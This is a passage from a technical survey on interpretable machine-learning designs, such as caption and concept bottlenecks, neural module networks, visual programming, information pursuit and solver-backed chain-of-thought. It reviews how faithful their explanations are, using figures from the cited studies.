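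The captioner may also recognise the species and describe a typical example. It could give a female goldfinch a black cap because it associates black caps with goldfinches. The program that removes names would leave "black cap" in place, so the explanation would present the cap as a reason for predicting goldfinch when the captioner had inferred the cap from the species. CUB's voted labels can cause the same problem. The program also removes only the terms on its list, so a synonym could get through, as "groom" did in the label-free CBM.

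An earlier experiment shows that text can be good for classification without being a good description. In *Reading Is Believing*, Udo and Koshinaka (2024) classified social media photographs by type of disaster, using several captioners to produce text and a fine-tuned language model, BERT, to classify it. With BLIP-2, which writes short, accurate captions, accuracy was 78.11%. With CLIP Interrogator, it was 85.09%, slightly above the 84.22% of the best image classifier they tested. But CLIP Interrogator is designed to write prompts for image generators. It starts with a caption and adds phrases that CLIP matches to the image from a list of about 100,000. It added the apt phrase "violent storm at sea" to a photograph of rough seas, but it also often produced irrelevant phrases such as "movie poster" and "youtube video screenshot". Udo and Koshinaka suggest that the extra phrases help in the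 same way as added variation in training data. Even irrelevant phrases may also help BERT identify the type of disaster, if CLIP reliably gives the same ones to similar images.

Even with perfect captions, the caption bottleneck would have another limitation. In Debot and Marra's terms, its representation is readable but its function is not, because RoBERTa is a neural network with over a hundred million parameters. The list of influential phrases is a post-hoc explanation of that network, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies to it. A useful check would be to have another model paraphrase every caption without changing its content, since any prediction that changed would have depended on the wording.

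### Adding a phrase to a caption

Cagliyan and colleagues tested faithfulness by editing the text. In each of three datasets, they took the test images from the 20 classes with the most errors, added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to every caption, and reran the same classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small everyday images) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
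| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% |

This shows that the classifier responds to the text, which is an advantage over a system that ignores its own explanation, but it is weak evidence for anything more. The phrase came from the same classifier, which had ranked it by how much it raised the correct class's score, so adding it to a caption should raise that score. The experimenters also needed to know the right answer to choose the phrase.

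The phrase also wasn't checked against the photograph. Adding "black cap" to the caption of a female goldfinch would count as a successful correction if the output changed to "goldfinch", even though the caption became less accurate. Koh and colleagues corrected concepts using labels that were imperfect on CUB but didn't come from the model under test. A closer equivalent to their method would be to have a birdwatcher correct each caption against its photograph before the classifier is rerun.

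The classifier still got the species wrong for 44.5% of the CUB images after it was given the phrase that counted most toward the correct one. The rest of the caption presumably favored another species, and similar species may share the phrase.

### Letting the classifier see the image too

Yamaguchi and Nishida make the opposite choice on both main design questions. They train the captioner on the classification task, so that it learns to mention what matters for classification, and they give the classifier image features as well as the text. Their basic version starts from BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2.

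Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, and errors in the final output can't pass back through it to train the captioner. During training, the model therefore passes on a weighted mixture of words at each position. At test time it writes ordinary sentences. Training minimises

L_cls − λ log p(e₀ | x),

where L_cls is the classification loss and e₀ is the caption that an unchanged copy of the original BLIP, which had already learned to write captions, produced for image x. The second term rewards the captioner for keeping e₀ probable, which stops it from forgetting how to write.

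Without that term, the model's explanation for a photograph of a lynx became "when when when when", and its explanation for a flycatcher became a string of 2s. Yet its accuracy on ImageNet was still 66.58%, compared with 67.83% for the full model and 65.21% for a black-box version of BLIP's image network. Either the predictions depended almost entirely on the image features, or the nonsense text had become a code that the model could use but people couldn't read. In both cases, the text would be worthless as an explanation. On birds, accuracy fell further, from 80.99% to 61.94%.

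To test whether the full model relies on its text, Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced each bird's explanation with random words. Accuracy fell from 80.99% to 44.42%, while using human-written descriptions instead raised it to 82.21%. They conclude that the explanation is a reliable account of the prediction. But guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so the model still identified a large share of the birds from the image features alone. The fall may also exaggerate the text's importance, because the classifier had never trained on random words, which may have disrupted its use of the image. Giving each bird another bird's description would be a better test.

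In one example, the model described a photograph of an ATR-42, a regional airliner, as a small white and blue plane on an airport runway, with a second plane behind it. That description fits many aircraft, so it can't be what distinguished the ATR-42 from the others.

Versions without image features show how much depends on the captioner. LLaVA, in the table below, is a larger vision-language model than BLIP.

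| Captioner | CUB, text only | CUB, text and image | ImageNet, text only | ImageNet, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 19.52 | 80.99 | 18.26 | 67.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.87 | 83.07 | 71.41 | 72.95 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 82.33 | 84.93 | 73.73 | 74.42 |

The side channel supplied most of the accuracy with BLIP, but when LLaVA is used, removing the channel lowers accuracy by less than three points, so there is little reason to keep it. These text-only versions also score higher on birds than the caption bottleneck's 76.92%, but Yamaguchi and Nishida report no step that removes class names. Training on the species labels rewards a captioner for writing the species name, and if the classifier reads "goldfinch" and answers "goldfinch", the caption doesn't explain how the bird was identified.

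### Documents and written summaries

When the input is already text, such as a restaurant review, the intermediate text is useful only if it is simpler than the original. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu et al., 2023) reduces each document to answers to a short list of questions. For the concept "menu variety", GPT-4 answers a question about how the review describes the menu and quotes the passage that supports its answer. A favourable answer becomes +1, an unfavourable one −1, and "uncertain" or "not applicable" 0. A linear model then predicts the rating from these numbers alone.

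GPT-4 also generates the concepts. Suppose the list so far has only "food quality" and "atmosphere". A three-star review that praises both but complains about the limited menu gets the same values, +1 and +1, as a five-star review that praises everything. The system finds pairs like this, gives them to GPT-4 and prompts it for a concept that would separate them. It keeps the new concept only if predictions on a sample of the training data improve, and stops after 30 rounds.

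Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 training examples each. The table gives its accuracy on five of them.

| Task | Text bottleneck | GPT-4 with up to ten examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Patent categories | 46.4% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
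| Fake news | 75.5% | 84.2% | 95.0% |

The method works well when a judgement is roughly a sum of separate opinions, as in a film review. Fake news detection is harder to break into separate parts. Ludan and colleagues point out that whether a claim is factual can depend on when someone made it, and a linear model can't make the effect of one concept depend on another.

The concept values were also less trustworthy for fake news. Crowdworkers answered the same questions as GPT-4, and for the median concept their answers matched GPT-4's 89% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 55% of the time on fake news. For a concept about fact-checking, GPT-4 answered that a text could be fact-checked even though it had no outside source to check the text against.

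This design's second stage is easier to read than the caption bottleneck's, because anyone can inspect the weights and each concept has only three possible values, so no extra information can be hidden in the decimals. A question can still leak the label by directly asking for it. The researchers rated the concepts themselves and judged that 15% leaked the label this way and 25% repeated another concept. On Yelp reviews, the concept "customer recommendation" led to a large improvement, but asking whether the customer recommends the restaurant is close to asking for the star rating.

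The readable list exposed a known bias in one dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer should depend on both sentences, but some of the chosen concepts concerned only one. A black-box model could exploit this bias without anyone noticing.

Measuring the concepts is expensive because each new document requires more GPT-4 calls as the number of concepts grows. *ClinStructor* (2025), a system for clinical notes, extracts all the features in one step instead of in repeated rounds. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) produce the concept labels with a small language model. For tasks with only a few labelled examples, *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts from the similarity between a text and each concept.

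In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) use free text as the intermediate step. One language model reads a student's past answers and writes a summary of what the student knows. A second language model receives only the summary and predicts whether the student will answer a new question correctly. A teacher can edit the summary before the second model receives it, for instance to add a misconception that came up in class.

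Berthon and van der Schaar simulate some of their students, so the true state of knowledge is available for comparison. One simulated student forgot to carry in addition and made mistakes with negative numbers and with the number 6. The generated summary covered the trouble with negative results and with multiplying by 6, but described the student as someone who "excels at addition". When GPT-4o received the true description instead of a generated one, it predicted 98% of answers correctly, so the hard part is writing the summary. The researchers train the first model by rewarding summaries that lead to correct predictions, which should make the summaries more informative. But the reward could also favour wording that helps the second model whether or not it is true of the student, a risk that a frozen captioner avoids.

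### What is lost in words

Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, tried to measure how much of an image a text description preserves. They generated images from 150 prompts with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked Gemini to describe each image, and generated a second image from the description. They then compared each pair of images in three ways.

| Measure | Average | Share past the researchers' threshold for loss |
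|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distance (difference in a trained network's features) | 0.635 | 99.3% |
| Structural similarity (match in local brightness, contrast and pattern; 1 is identical) | 0.355 | 91.5% |
| Colour distance (difference in the average and spread of red, green and blue) | 30.17 | 19.9% |

They conclude that passing through language causes consistent, substantial loss. The images do differ, but the study can't show how much of the difference the description caused, because an image generator produces different pictures from the same prompt and the researchers did not generate two images from one prompt for comparison. They also tested only one family of models. A smaller problem is that some pairs may be missing from the analysis, since the last two percentages are impossible with 150 pairs but all three are possible with 141.

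Much of the loss these measures record wouldn't matter to a classifier either. Moving a goldfinch from the left of a picture to the right lowers the structural similarity but leaves the species as easy to recognise as before. One prompt asked for a white creature with "drooping rabbity ears, and cute little fangs". Gemini's description mentions white fur, floppy ears and two tiny pointed fangs, so it kept all the features a person would list as concepts. According to Kodathala and Vunnam, the losses were mostly in artistic style, exact colour and layout.

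For a classifier, the better test is whether a model can answer questions about the image from the description alone. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a range of models caption 657 images, then had a language model answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions using only the captions. They had already removed questions that a language model could answer without the image. Accuracy was lower than when the captioning models answered from the images themselves, by 9.2 to 16.4 percentage points for the strongest commercial models and by 11 to 32.4 points for openly available ones. Two models that were about one point apart when answering from images could be up to 32 points apart when another model relied on their captions, so a model that can see a detail may still leave it out of its caption.

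*Read Before You Use* (2026) reports similar losses in systems that store captions in place of images. Of 245 stored images that were sufficient to answer a question, 67.3% could be replaced with captions from a Qwen3-VL model and still be sufficient, compared with 60.8% for captions from GPT-4o mini. In one case, the captions described a whiteboard with dates on it but omitted that some were crossed out, which was needed to answer the question.

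In both studies, the captioner wasn't given the question. The caption bottleneck's checklist of attributes partly solves this, since the prompt for a bird dataset can ask for the bill to be described. But the checklist covers a whole dataset and may omit the detail that separates two particular species. If the caption leaves that detail out, the classifier can't recover it, because it has no access to the photograph.

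## Breaking a task into programs and questions

In *visual question answering*, a system receives a picture and a question about it, so the question can guide what the system examines. Some systems first turn the question into a series of steps, then carry them out on the picture. A person can read each step and its result.

### Networks assembled from modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) builds a different neural network for each question about a picture, using reusable parts called *modules*. Most modules output an attention map, a grid of numbers that should be high wherever the picture shows the relevant object.

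| Module | What it should do |
|---|---|
| `attend[red]` | Mark the red things in the picture |
| `re-attend[above]` | Shift the marked area upwards |
| `combine[and]` | Keep the area that two maps both mark |
| `classify[color]` | Name the colour of the marked area |
| `measure[is]` | Answer whether a map marks anything |

A grammar parser reduces the question to its main words, and fixed rules turn those words into a layout of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout is

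`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

The network marks the circles, shifts the marks to the space above them, and keeps whatever overlaps with the red things. If anything is left, the answer is yes. On a set of such questions about abstract shapes, this method beat its competitors by up to 25 percentage points. The modules learn together from pictures, questions and correct answers, without labels for where the circles are. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), the same group replaced the fixed layout rules with a network that learns by trial and error which layouts lead to correct answers.

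The 2015 system also has a recurrent network that reads the question and predicts an answer without using the picture. The system combines this prediction with that of the modules. This restores details that the parser drops, such as the plural in "what are flying?", and supplies a sensible guess when the picture is poor. For example, the system can answer "brown" when asked for the colour of a bear, even if no module has found the bear.

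### Modules that do each other's work

Programmers choose the modules' names, but training on final answers does nothing to make `attend[circle]` find circles. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names say. Their visual task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For "all the dogs are black", the program is

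`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

An ordinary module network correctly answered "false" for one example, but its `find[dogs]` module had missed one of the dogs. The module had merged two steps, finding dogs and checking their colour, so a reader would misunderstand how the network reached its answer.

To measure how often this happens, experts drew the correct boxes for every module's output in 536 examples. Each network received the correct program, so any mistakes came from the modules. The highest possible F1 score was 0.89, because the modules could only choose among boxes that an object detector had proposed.

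| System | Accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, after training some modules on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also restricted to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

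The flexible counter receives image features as well as the previous module's output, so it can learn to find the dogs itself. In one case, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, and the counter still returned the correct number. A counter that only adds up probabilities can't find the dogs itself, but it makes other mistakes. For example, if 20 boxes without dogs each have a probability of 5%, it counts one dog.

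The last row deals with leakage between words. Language networks compute a word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may also encode "red". `find[car]` can then return only the red cars, which makes `filter[red]` redundant. Computing each vector from the module's own words prevents this.

The most faithful version was 2.5 points less accurate than the least faithful one, and its F1 score was only about half of what was possible. Scores also varied by object, averaging 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. Faithful modules didn't help the networks handle new kinds of visual program, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On questions about text passages, however, extra training labels for the modules' outputs raised the score on unfamiliar question types from 32.3 to 78.3. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether modules perform their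 intended functions.

### Running a program on a table of objects

One way to stop modules from taking over each other's work is to have ordinary code do the reasoning. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu et al., 2018) splits the system into three parts.

1. A scene parser finds each object in the picture and writes a row for it in a table, with its shape, size, colour, material and position.
2. A question parser, which is another neural network, translates the question into a program.
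3. An executor, written in Python with no learned parts, runs the program on the table.

The executor's only information about the picture is a table, which is a concept layer with one row of concepts per object. To answer "How many red cubes are there?", the executor keeps the rows with "red" and "cube" and counts them.

This system answered 99.8% of questions correctly on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solids, where people scored 92.6%. A later system, *NeSyCoCo* (2024), reached 99.7%, so CLEVR no longer separates the best methods. CLEVR also suits readable tables unusually well, because the program that drew its pictures used a short list of attributes that a table can cover completely. A complete table is rarely possible for photographs.

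The question parser first learned from 270 example programs and then by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. A wrong program that happens to give the right answer earns the same reward as the right program. Yi and colleagues found that an earlier system, IEP, tended to write long, wrong programs that led to correct answers. Even after training on 9,000 example programs, IEP recovered only half of the correct programs, while their own parser recovered 88% after 500 examples. Their system has a smaller flaw of the same kind. If one step of a program returns a type of value that the next step can't use, the system picks an answer at random, which may be right.

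### Code written by a language model

Yi and colleagues needed example programs and a fixed list of attributes for one artificial world. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which needs no training for a new task. VisProg gives the language model GPT-3 a few questions with handwritten programs, followed by the new question, and GPT-3 writes a program to answer it. The program can call 20 modules, including an object detector, a question-answering network, cropping tools and arithmetic. GPT-3 never receives the picture, so the system gets all its information about the picture from the modules.

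One question asks whether a small truck is to the left or the right of the people wearing helmets. The program locates the people, crops the picture to the area on their left, and uses the question-answering network to check whether that area contains a small truck. It returns "left" if so and "right" otherwise. Reading the program reveals that it will wrongly return "right" if the network overlooks a truck on the left or if there is no truck.

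On GQA, a set of questions about photographs that often take several steps to answer, VisProg scored 2.7 points higher than the question-answering network it calls. Splitting a question into easier ones therefore helped that network. VisProg can also save a picture of every intermediate result, which lets a user find the step that failed and reword the instruction.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) lets the language model write unrestricted Python. The model, Codex, receives a description of the available functions and a question, such as "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" For this question, Codex wrote the following program.

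| Step | What carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the muffins | GLIP, an object detector | 8 boxes |
| Find the children | GLIP | 2 boxes |
| Count both lists and divide | Python | 4 |

Codex translated "fair" into an equal split, which anyone can check in the code. A person can also change an intermediate result, such as the number of children. With four children instead of two, the same program returns 2.

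ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the vision-language model it uses for simple questions. Neither was trained on GQA. The best system trained on it scored 72.1%.

### How errors compound

A program with more steps has more chances to go wrong. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the program is right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. With ten such steps, it is right about 60% of the time. For a five-step program to be right 95% of the time, each step must be right about 99% of the time.

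Real programs don't meet these assumptions exactly. The muffin program drops remainders when it divides, so the answer would still be 4 if the detector counted nine muffins, but 3 if it counted seven. Errors can also be related, since a blurred photograph may cause errors in every module.

Training the modules together would let later ones compensate for the mistakes of earlier ones, but it also let the flexible counter in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment learn to do without `find`. Modules that are trained separately and then kept fixed can't learn to compensate, so errors pass from one module to the next, though a person can at least trace them.

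### What an executed program explains

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the program, because the answer is whatever Python computes from the modules' outputs, and anyone who reruns the lines by hand will get the same result. The guarantee doesn't extend to the modules. GLIP is a neural network, and the code doesn't show why it labeled something a muffin or whether it would also label a cupcake as one.

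The program therefore explains more when more of the work happens in the code. In one of Surís and colleagues' examples, the question is what a boy did after dropping some sparkles on the floor. The program picks out a later frame of the video and uses BLIP-2 to describe the boy, which returns "a child running with fire in his hands". It then passes the description, the question and the possible answers to GPT-3, which chooses "pick it up". The description doesn't mention picking anything up, so GPT-3's choice was presumably a guess from the wording of the question and the options. A reader can see every step of the program, but not how GPT-3 chose the answer.

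In the extreme case, a program could be a single line that sends the whole question to BLIP-2. This program would be faithful, but it would not explain how the answer was reached. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes a related failure in systems that call visual tools, where the calls run correctly and follow the expected format but supply no evidence relevant to the answer.

Surís and colleagues propose testing whether a module matters by replacing its output with an uninformative default and measuring how far accuracy falls on the questions that use it. For example, the object detector might return the whole picture. On a task of locating described objects, disabling the Python operations reduced accuracy about as much as disabling the vision modules. This is evidence that the programs' logic contributes to the results.

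Newer systems change which parts are fixed. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) converts a VisProg program into a graph of probabilities, so that errors in the final answer can be used to train the vision modules. This may make the modules more accurate, but Subramanian and colleagues found that under this kind of training, modules performed tasks meant for other modules. Anyone using the method has good reason to repeat their test.

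*PyVision* (2025) argues that fixed toolsets limit VisProg and ViperGPT to what their detectors can do, and has a multimodal model write its own tools while it works on a task. A person can read a tool written in plain Python more easily than a neural detector. But if the model also receives the picture, it may answer from the picture regardless of what its tools return.

*VisualCoding* (2026) has a language model write one program for a whole family of questions and revise it by running it on labelled examples. The program then stays fixed, along with a rule for which inputs it suits. If a new input satisfies the rule, the program's output is the answer. A reviewer can study this one program carefully, whereas ViperGPT writes a new one for every question.

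### Choosing the next question

In a program, one wrong step can ruin the answer. *Information pursuit* instead treats each step as a piece of evidence, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one. The system has a fixed list of questions Q about the input X and wants to predict the output Y. At each step it asks the question q in Q that maximises

I(q(X); Y | answers so far).

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much the answer to q is expected to reduce uncertainty about Y. The system stops when it is confident enough in its prediction.

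Suppose a bird is equally likely to be a goldfinch or a warbler, so the uncertainty about its species is 1 bit. The numbers below are made up.

| Question | "Yes" for goldfinches | "Yes" for warblers | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the breast yellow? | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Does it have a black cap? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Is the bill cone-shaped? | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

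The system asks about the cap first. If the answer is yes, the probability of a goldfinch rises to 90%. A system that stops asking at 85% would now answer "goldfinch", and one that stops at 95% would ask about the bill. If the two answers are independent for birds of the same species, another yes would raise the probability to 97% and a no would lower it to 69%.

In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to chest radiology reports, predicting from a report's text whether a particular condition is present. To write the questions, they extracted over 590,000 short facts from about 220,000 reports, grouped similar facts and kept 520 representative ones, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". The language model Flan-T5 reads a report and answers yes, no or unknown for each fact.

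Computing the mutual information exactly would require a model of how all 520 answers vary together. Ge and colleagues instead train two small networks on random sets of answered questions. One chooses the next question, and the other predicts the condition from the answers so far. Training rewards choices that make the next prediction more accurate. The system stops at 85% confidence or after 200 questions.

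The network that chooses the questions receives only the earlier answers, not the report. Unlike a captioner's choice of what to mention, its choice of questions can't carry hidden information about the report. An answer of "unknown" can still be evidence, since a radiologist who doesn't mention the heart may have found nothing wrong with it.

The table gives average precision, where 1 is perfect, on the six conditions Ge and colleagues tested. CXR-BERT is a language model trained on medical text, and the two versions differ in how much of the model was retrained for the task.

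| Condition | CXR-BERT, last layer retrained | CXR-BERT, fully retrained | Concept bottleneck | IP-CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.900 | 0.984 | 0.947 | 0.972 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.361 | 0.992 | 0.345 | 0.578 |
| Support devices | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.864 | 0.964 | 0.791 | 0.892 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.874 | 0.925 |
| Pneumonia | 0.449 | 0.641 | 0.432 | 0.468 |

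IP-CRR beat the concept bottleneck on every condition, likely because its predictor is a neural network, while a standard concept bottleneck uses a weighted sum. The result doesn't show that choosing questions in a good order improves accuracy, because the scores in the table are for IP-CRR with all of its questions answered.

The fully retrained black box did better still, by a little on some conditions and by a lot on calcified aorta. Ge and colleagues attribute the gap to the black box's size and complexity. An incomplete list of questions could also explain the aorta result. The black box can learn to recognise any wording radiologists use for calcification, while IP-CRR needs a question that covers it.

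Asking the most informative questions first shortens the explanations. For lung opacity, average precision was nearly 0.95 after 30 questions and 0.97 after 100. In one example, the system found lung opacity after nine questions, and a reader can follow how the probability changed after each answer. But most conditions took up to 150 questions to reach 95% confidence, which is more than a busy radiologist is likely to check.

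### Reasoning steps that a solver executes

Language models can also break a problem into steps in ordinary prose, which is called chain-of-thought. The model can still read the original question when it writes its answer, so information from the question can affect the answer without passing through the written steps. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reproduce a solution to a school maths problem whose final answer is 0, a number that appears nowhere in the preceding reasoning.

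Editing a step would test whether the model uses it. Suppose the written steps divide 8 muffins equally between 2 children, and someone changes the 8 to a 6 before the model writes its answer. If the answer changes from 4 to 3, the model used that step. If it stays at 4, the written steps didn't determine the answer. The model may have ignored the edited step, or gone back to the question and corrected the number.

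Asking a judge to read the chain is easier but less conclusive. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) gives a language model instructions for auditing chains this way. Under these instructions, a chain with a mistake counts as faithful if the model really reasoned that way, while sudden jumps and hidden steps count as signs of unfaithfulness. A judge with only the text can spot a gap between two steps, but it can't tell whether the model used a step that looks sensible.

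Lyu and colleagues close the side channel by taking the answer out of the language model's hands. Their method has two stages.

1. A language model translates the question into a chain that mixes comments in English with statements in a formal language, such as Python.
2. A solver, which is an ordinary program with no learned parts, executes the formal statements and returns the answer.

For example, suppose a story mentions that Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The language model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver has a rule that a daughter's son is a grandson, so it returns "grandson". If someone changed "son" to "daughter" in the model's first statement, the solver would have to give a different answer.

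Lyu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought, using Codex for both. They also tested removing the solver and having Codex write the answer itself after the formal steps.

| Task | Ordinary chain | With solver | Change in points when they removed the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% | −50.8 |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% | −22.9 |
| Family relations | 48.5% | 58.9% | −19.4 |
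| Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4% | 89.3% | +2.9 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% | – |

The drop in performance on school maths shows that Codex often could not work out the result of steps it had just written. Part of the reason may be that the program names quantities whose values are not computed until it runs, whereas an ordinary chain of reasoning states each result along the way. The robot plans barely need a solver, because each action corresponds to one step in the chain.

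StrategyQA asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which are difficult mostly because they require facts that a solver can't supply. Codex was also trained on little Datalog, the formal language used for this task, and 29% of the errors that Lyu and colleagues examined on this task were syntax errors.

The solver's answer follows from the chain even when the chain is wrong. Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its chain included the claim that "Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India". Among the StrategyQA chains that led to correct answers, human raters judged only 66.7% to be completely correct, compared with over 90% for maths. *Logic-LM* (2023), which also pairs a language model with a solver, describes the reasoning as faithful if the model has formulated the problem correctly. That condition is needed for the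 answer to be right, but the chain shows how the solver reached its answer even when the formulation is bad.

The guarantee doesn't cover the English comments, because the solver ignores them and nothing forces them to match the code. A reader who can't program and relies on the comments has to trust the language model to describe its own code correctly. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on most of the tasks Lyu and colleagues tested, but they were crucial for the family relations task.

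Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to chain is also opaque. Codex might reach an answer early and then write statements that lead to it. In the extreme case, it could write a single line that sets the answer to 4, which the solver would then return.

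## Concept layers inside image generators and language models

A classifier's label predictor only has to choose from a fixed set of answers, but a generator has to produce every pixel of a picture or every word of a paragraph, which a short list of concepts can't fully specify. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so an image generator that received nothing else could produce at most 256 different faces. Generators therefore usually need unnamed numbers added to the concept layer. These are much like the side channels in some classifiers, though classifiers can often do without them.

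### Inserting the layer into an image generator

An image generator turns a list of random numbers z into a picture x. Its layers can be split into two parts, g₁ and g₂, so that w = g₁(z) and x = g₂(w). The concept layer goes between them. It receives w, estimates which concepts the picture will have, and passes g₂ a new vector computed from those estimates.

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail and colleagues (2024) build the layer into the generator before training. The model learns vectors for each concept and combines them into the input for g₂. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that the layer also has an unnamed part for whatever the concepts leave out, and that an extra loss pushes the unnamed vectors to be at right angles to the concept vectors. This is meant to keep the two from encoding the same information,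 but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) are at right angles for every s, yet both encode s.

The whole generator has to be trained from scratch on real images with concept labels. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training time for one image model at 240 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Its method instead starts from a trained generator, keeps g₁ and g₂ frozen, and adds only a small autoencoder. The encoder E turns w into a concept vector c, and the decoder D turns c into a replacement for w. For faces, c has 16 logits, two for each of eight concepts (such as "smiling" and "not smiling"), plus 40 unnamed numbers.

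The autoencoder trains on generated pictures, with three objectives.

1. **Reconstruction.** The decoder's output should be close to w, and the picture drawn from it should be close to the original picture.
2. **Concept labels.** A separate model labels each generated picture, and the encoder's concept values should match those labels. The labelling model can be a classifier trained on labelled photographs, or CLIP, which needs only the concept names.
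3. **Response to edits.** The program picks a concept at random, swaps its logits and draws the edited picture. The labelling model should then find that this concept has changed and that the other named concepts have not. The encoder should reach the same result from the edited vector.

The third objective also discourages the unnamed numbers from encoding the same information as the named ones. An edit leaves the unnamed numbers unchanged, so if they encoded "not smiling", the decoder could keep drawing a closed mouth.

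A user edits a picture the same way. If "smiling" has a logit of −0.7 and "not smiling" has 2.1, the user swaps the two values. This way the user doesn't have to choose a new number, unlike when correcting Koh and colleagues' logits.

### Edits that bypass the concept layer

Kulkarni and colleagues offer a second way to edit. A program searches for a small change δ to w, with no entry larger than 0.1, that makes the encoder predict the desired concepts. The vector w + δ then goes straight to g₂. The search method comes from adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to fool a classifier.

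This kind of edit doesn't use the decoder, so Kulkarni and colleagues built a simpler version without one, the *concept controller*, which is just a concept predictor attached to w. It trains faster, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the generator a concept bottleneck, because the picture no longer depends on the concept values.

*Steerability* is the percentage of generated pictures that lacked a target concept but had it after editing, according to a separate classifier. The table gives this percentage for eight face concepts and ten bird concepts. A GAN (generative adversarial network) draws a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model forms one by removing noise over many steps.

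| Method | Faces, GAN | Birds, GAN | Faces, diffusion | Birds, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | 25.6 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Autoencoder, swapped logits | 47.1 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 25.8 |
| Autoencoder, search | 59.9 | 45.1 | 37.5 | 37.3 |
| Concept controller, search | 50.8 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 45.4 |

In every column, edits that passed through the readable layer failed more than half the time. The two highest-scoring methods both bypass that layer. On larger bird pictures from StyleGAN2, a more advanced GAN, swapping logits worked only 10.5% of the time, while the search worked 65.1%. These results are decent evidence that people can control a generator through named concepts, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck provides that control.

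Image quality follows the same pattern. The usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. For StyleGAN2 faces, it was 7.66 without a concept layer, 9.52 with the autoencoder, and 7.67 for pictures edited by search. In Ismail and colleagues' model, whose generator and concept layer were trained together, the layer raised the distance only from 9.0 to 9.1.

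The two groups' methods should be compared with some caution, because Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier paper's results with the released code and copied the first row of the table from that paper. Their own main results also depend on labelling models trained on human concept labels. Using CLIP as the labelling model avoids those labels but weakens control. The success rate of swapped logits on StyleGAN2 faces fell by about half, from 40.3% to 20.6%, and the encoder's concept accuracy fell from 86.0% to 67.3%.

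### What the steerability score misses

Kulkarni and colleagues had online workers check the classifier's results on about 100 pictures per concept and method. For swapped logits, the workers judged 77.3% of the "smiling" edits successful, compared with 65.9% for the classifier. For "female", the figures were 17.7% and 17.0%. The classifier doesn't seem to overestimate how often the target concept appears, at least for these two concepts.

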